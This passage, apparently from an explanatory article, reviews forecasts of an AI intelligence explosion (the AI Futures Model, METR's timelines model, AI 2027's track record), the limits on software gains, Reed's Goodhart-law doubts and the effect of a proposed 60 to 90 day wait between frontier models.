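| 0.2 | 9 years | almost a billion billion-fold |

The last row uses the low λ implied by Forethought's cautious guess. When acceleration is this gradual, software has to improve enormously before the pace rises tenfold, and it would probably reach its limits first. So with an r of 1.4, the pace could rise tenfold in 17 months or never do so.

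### Simulating the uncertainty

Davidson and Houlden (2025) ran simulations in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* with a range of values for the initial jump in speed, r, and how far software is from its limits. They concluded that there was about a 60% chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

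These are years of total progress at recent rates, including gains from larger training budgets. If software normally supplies half of all progress, it has to improve six times as fast to deliver three years' worth in one year, and twenty times as fast to deliver ten. Chan and colleagues' tenfold pace for software falls between the two.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, treats the quality of research decisions as the main driver. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) first predicts when AI will automate coding, then when it will match the best people at "research taste", the ability to choose research directions, select experiments and learn from the results. The last stage covers progress from that point to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at virtually all intellectual work. Forecasters often call the period from automated coding to superintelligence the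 "takeoff".

In 38% of the simulations, improvements in taste alone made each doubling of research speed take less time than the last. In the median case, each doubling took 20% longer than the one before. Progress could still continue because the model, unlike Davidson and Houlden's, includes growth in the supply of chips. Eli Lifland, one of its creators, put the chance of a takeoff lasting less than a year at 30%. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project updated the model to include the time companies need to train a new AI before they benefit from better software, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

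### Why the dates keep moving

Forecasts of when the takeoff will begin are even less stable. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that the AI Futures Model's date for automated coding could move from 2028 to 2049 depending on a single assumption, whether each doubling of AI's time horizon gets easier or harder. METR's alternative model has 8 adjustable numbers instead of 33, and its median date for AI doing more than 99% of AI research is late 2032.

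The AI Futures Project responded to this weakness in August by adding forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who works on the model, estimated that AI made programmers at the leading companies twice as fast. He expected the gain (the speed-up minus 1) to double every five months. He thought that at a 20-fold speed-up, a company would rather lose all its human programmers than its AI.

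If the gain doubles every five months, it will grow from 1 to 19 in about 21 months, reaching 19 in spring 2028. If AI was making programmers only 1.2 times as fast in August, the date is a year later. If the gain doubles every ten months, the date moves to early 2030. The date therefore depends more on the rate of improvement, which is hard to estimate from staff surveys, than on the current level.

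In December 2025, Lifland thought AI would most likely automate coding around mid-2032. Eleven months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately and substantially slowed progress. A company with such a system would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

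Lifland and colleagues changed their forecasts largely because of METR's assessment of Anthropic, which they took to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. But METR put the overall speed-up at anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, so AI's contribution could be anything from about 1.2 to more than 2 times. The forecasters also published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors. Their new forecast makes 2027 worth taking seriously, but it shifted by more than four years in eleven months, which is a reason not to rely on any single date.

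### How AI 2027 has compared with events

The best-known scenario of an intelligence explosion is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, goes from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were somewhat later.

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. A takeoff at that pace would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By August, the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%.

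*AI 2027*'s section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", was accurate. The scenario was also roughly right that the best Chinese models would be about six months behind; the AI Futures Project measured a gap of about seven months. But it wrongly predicted that China would merge its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026. The group's largest error was its forecast of public concern about AI, at least by the survey it had chosen. An outside scorecard from April, *AI 2027 tracker*, rated 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, and four as behind. Many of the others were too early to judge.

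In August, AI's speedup of research was further behind the scenario's forecast than most of the other measures were. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that it was five months ahead. Most of that reversal probably comes from METR's new estimate, because the speedup is unlikely to have grown that much in three months.

The scenario has therefore been a good guide to the gradual automation of coding. This is weaker evidence for its forecast for 2027, which depends on how AI research progresses once people no longer do it. The group found that it had overlooked diminishing returns in the period before AI automates coding when it built its original timeline model. It corrected this and its estimates of how much early AI systems would help, which together added about two years to the forecast.

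### What would end an acceleration

Acceleration stops when r falls below 1, which happens before software reaches its limits. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* estimates that better software could multiply effective compute by about 10 trillion, or 13 factors of ten, before reaching its limits. It estimates that better chips could add about 6 more factors of ten, producing more chips about 5, and collecting solar power in space another 9.

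The hardware estimates depend largely on physical limits, such as how much energy a calculation needs and how much sunlight reaches the earth. The software limit is much more of a guess, because nobody knows the minimum computation that learning requires. In a comment on his paper with Houlden, Davidson said he had asked various people how software might become more efficient than the human brain and how large the gains could be, and others had then reviewed the results. He called the estimates especially speculative and agreed that the simulations should have used a wider range, which would make very dramatic explosions more likely. A wider range could also include limits close enough to end an explosion early.

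An explosion could be short even if its limit is distant. Thirteen factors of ten is about 43 doublings. Effective training compute, which counts both better software and larger training runs, has recently doubled about every three months. At that pace, 43 doublings would take almost 11 years. Forethought puts the theoretical maximum speed at about one doubling a day, at which 43 doublings would take about six weeks. The real maximum is probably far lower, because a company can't train a large new model every day.

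If a software explosion fades, the chip-design and chip-production loops could still keep AI improving and might produce a second, slower acceleration. By then, the AI systems doing the design work could be far more capable than today's. Lifland raised his estimate of the chance of a takeoff within three years from 43% to 60%, largely because of these loops and wider economic automation. Brendan Halstead, a co-author, thinks a takeoff of more than five years would be "quite unlikely" after accounting for AI's work on hardware.

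### Would faster AI research make AI better at everything?

These forecasts mostly measure progress by how efficiently software uses compute or how good AI is at AI research. Ord warns that such a measure could keep rising without AI becoming better than people at everything. Even with unlimited compute, today's methods might not produce a system that excels at work nobody can score reliably.

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, uses this to argue that automating AI research won't quickly lead to general superintelligence. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. He thinks an AI system that improved itself inside a data centre would keep getting better at tests without becoming equally good at real work.

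Reed argues that AI gets good at what it can practise, and that companies lack the material for most kinds of practice. Programmers left behind huge amounts of code, the product of their work, but for most other jobs the internet offers only descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning from these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He also points to Mechanize, which builds training exercises for AI. By the company's own account, an engineer there spends about a week on an exercise that corrects a single weakness in a leading model. Reed doubts that anyone would work this way if skills transferred easily from one task to another.

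Reed expects some critics to reply that better algorithms will let AI learn from much less data, but he says this can't help where the relevant data doesn't exist. Others might suggest that AI could practise in simulations. He answers that researchers can't tell whether a simulation teaches a skill without checking against reality. On one widely used coding test, for example, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. A simulation also can't reveal what customers will want from a product that doesn't exist yet, because their preferences only become clear when they can buy it.

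The strongest reply is that AI could learn on the job, as people do. A new employee doesn't need millions of examples, and an AI system that learned as efficiently could share what it learned with every copy. Reed doubts that automated researchers could develop such a method without a wide variety of real problems to test it on. That would be a serious obstacle for an isolated data centre, but AI companies have customers in many industries who bring them new problems every day. The companies may not have permission to train on all of that work, however.

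Kokotajlo had already suggested in December 2025 that AI might make up for learning inefficiently by learning from all the agents in use. He also thought that AI might automate most AI research without first learning as efficiently as people do. Automated researchers could find better learning methods soon afterwards. Reed gives good reasons to doubt that this would be easy, but he doesn't show that it would take long.

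His argument is also much weaker against an explosion in AI research, where a system can often test an idea within hours. Chan and colleagues accept that AI could become superhuman at mathematics and hacking long before it is superhuman at everything. If Reed is right, the economic loop would provide more than money, because selling AI to more kinds of businesses would also give it more kinds of work to learn from.

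### Medicine as a test case

Even with better AI, medical researchers would still have to wait for experiments on living things. Suppose a new drug takes three years to design and test in the laboratory, then seven years of trials on patients. If AI made the first stage instant, the drug would still take seven years. Regulators might accept shorter trials, but researchers can't learn whether a drug is safe after five years of use without waiting five years.

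AI could still speed up medicine as a whole. If one in ten drugs now succeeds in trials and AI raises that to one in two, the same number of trials produces five times as many useful drugs. Reed mentions that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects AI to deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in a decade, or five to ten times the normal pace. The higher success rate alone would reach the lower end of that range. However, AI would need to learn which drugs work, and each trial takes years to produce results.

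The delay would also affect safety. Chan and colleagues note that AI could help people design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to each patient. A sudden advance in AI could therefore increase the danger faster than it improved the defences.

### What a 60 to 90 day wait would do

Since August, the AI Futures Project has assumed in its forecasts that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Governments could prevent that. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

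If a company normally takes 90 days to build each new model and does nothing during the wait, a 60-day wait lengthens the cycle to 150 days and a 90-day wait lengthens it to 180. If each new model is twice as good as the last by some measure, then after a year AI would be about 17 times as good without a wait, 5 times with a 60-day wait and 4 times with a 90-day wait. The next table shows how the effect changes if AI shortens the time needed to build a model.

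| Time to build a model | Models per year, no wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 4.1 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 10 days | 36.5 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

The wait would slow development much more during an explosion than at today's pace. If AI cut the building time from 90 days to 10, a company would go from about 4 models a year to 36 without a wait, but only from 2 to about 4 with a 90-day wait. The wait would also set a minimum length for the development cycle, which by Ord's argument rules out growth becoming infinite by any date.

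In practice, the company would keep working with its older model during the wait. Suppose the new model does research twice as fast as the old one and would need 90 days to build a successor. During a 60-day wait, the old model does 30 days' worth of that work, which leaves 60 days for the new one. The whole cycle takes 120 days, instead of the 150 it would take if work stopped during the wait. With a 90-day wait, it takes 135 days instead of 180. The delay would be shorter if the new model were only slightly better, so the rule would slow progress most after a large jump in ability.

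Companies could also try to avoid the rule by making many small improvements, none of which produced a "much stronger" model. Regulators could respond by comparing each model with the last one that had completed a wait. Even then, the rule would limit how often companies could make a large improvement, but not how large it could be. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments also consider limiting how much capabilities can increase within a given period. Such a limit would address the problem directly, but regulators would need a measure of capability that companies couldn't easily manipulate.

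Governments could choose a far longer delay. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that the group recommends but does not predict, the United States and China jointly postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. If only one country imposed a delay, developers elsewhere could still use their newest models immediately, and that country would face growing pressure to end the delay.
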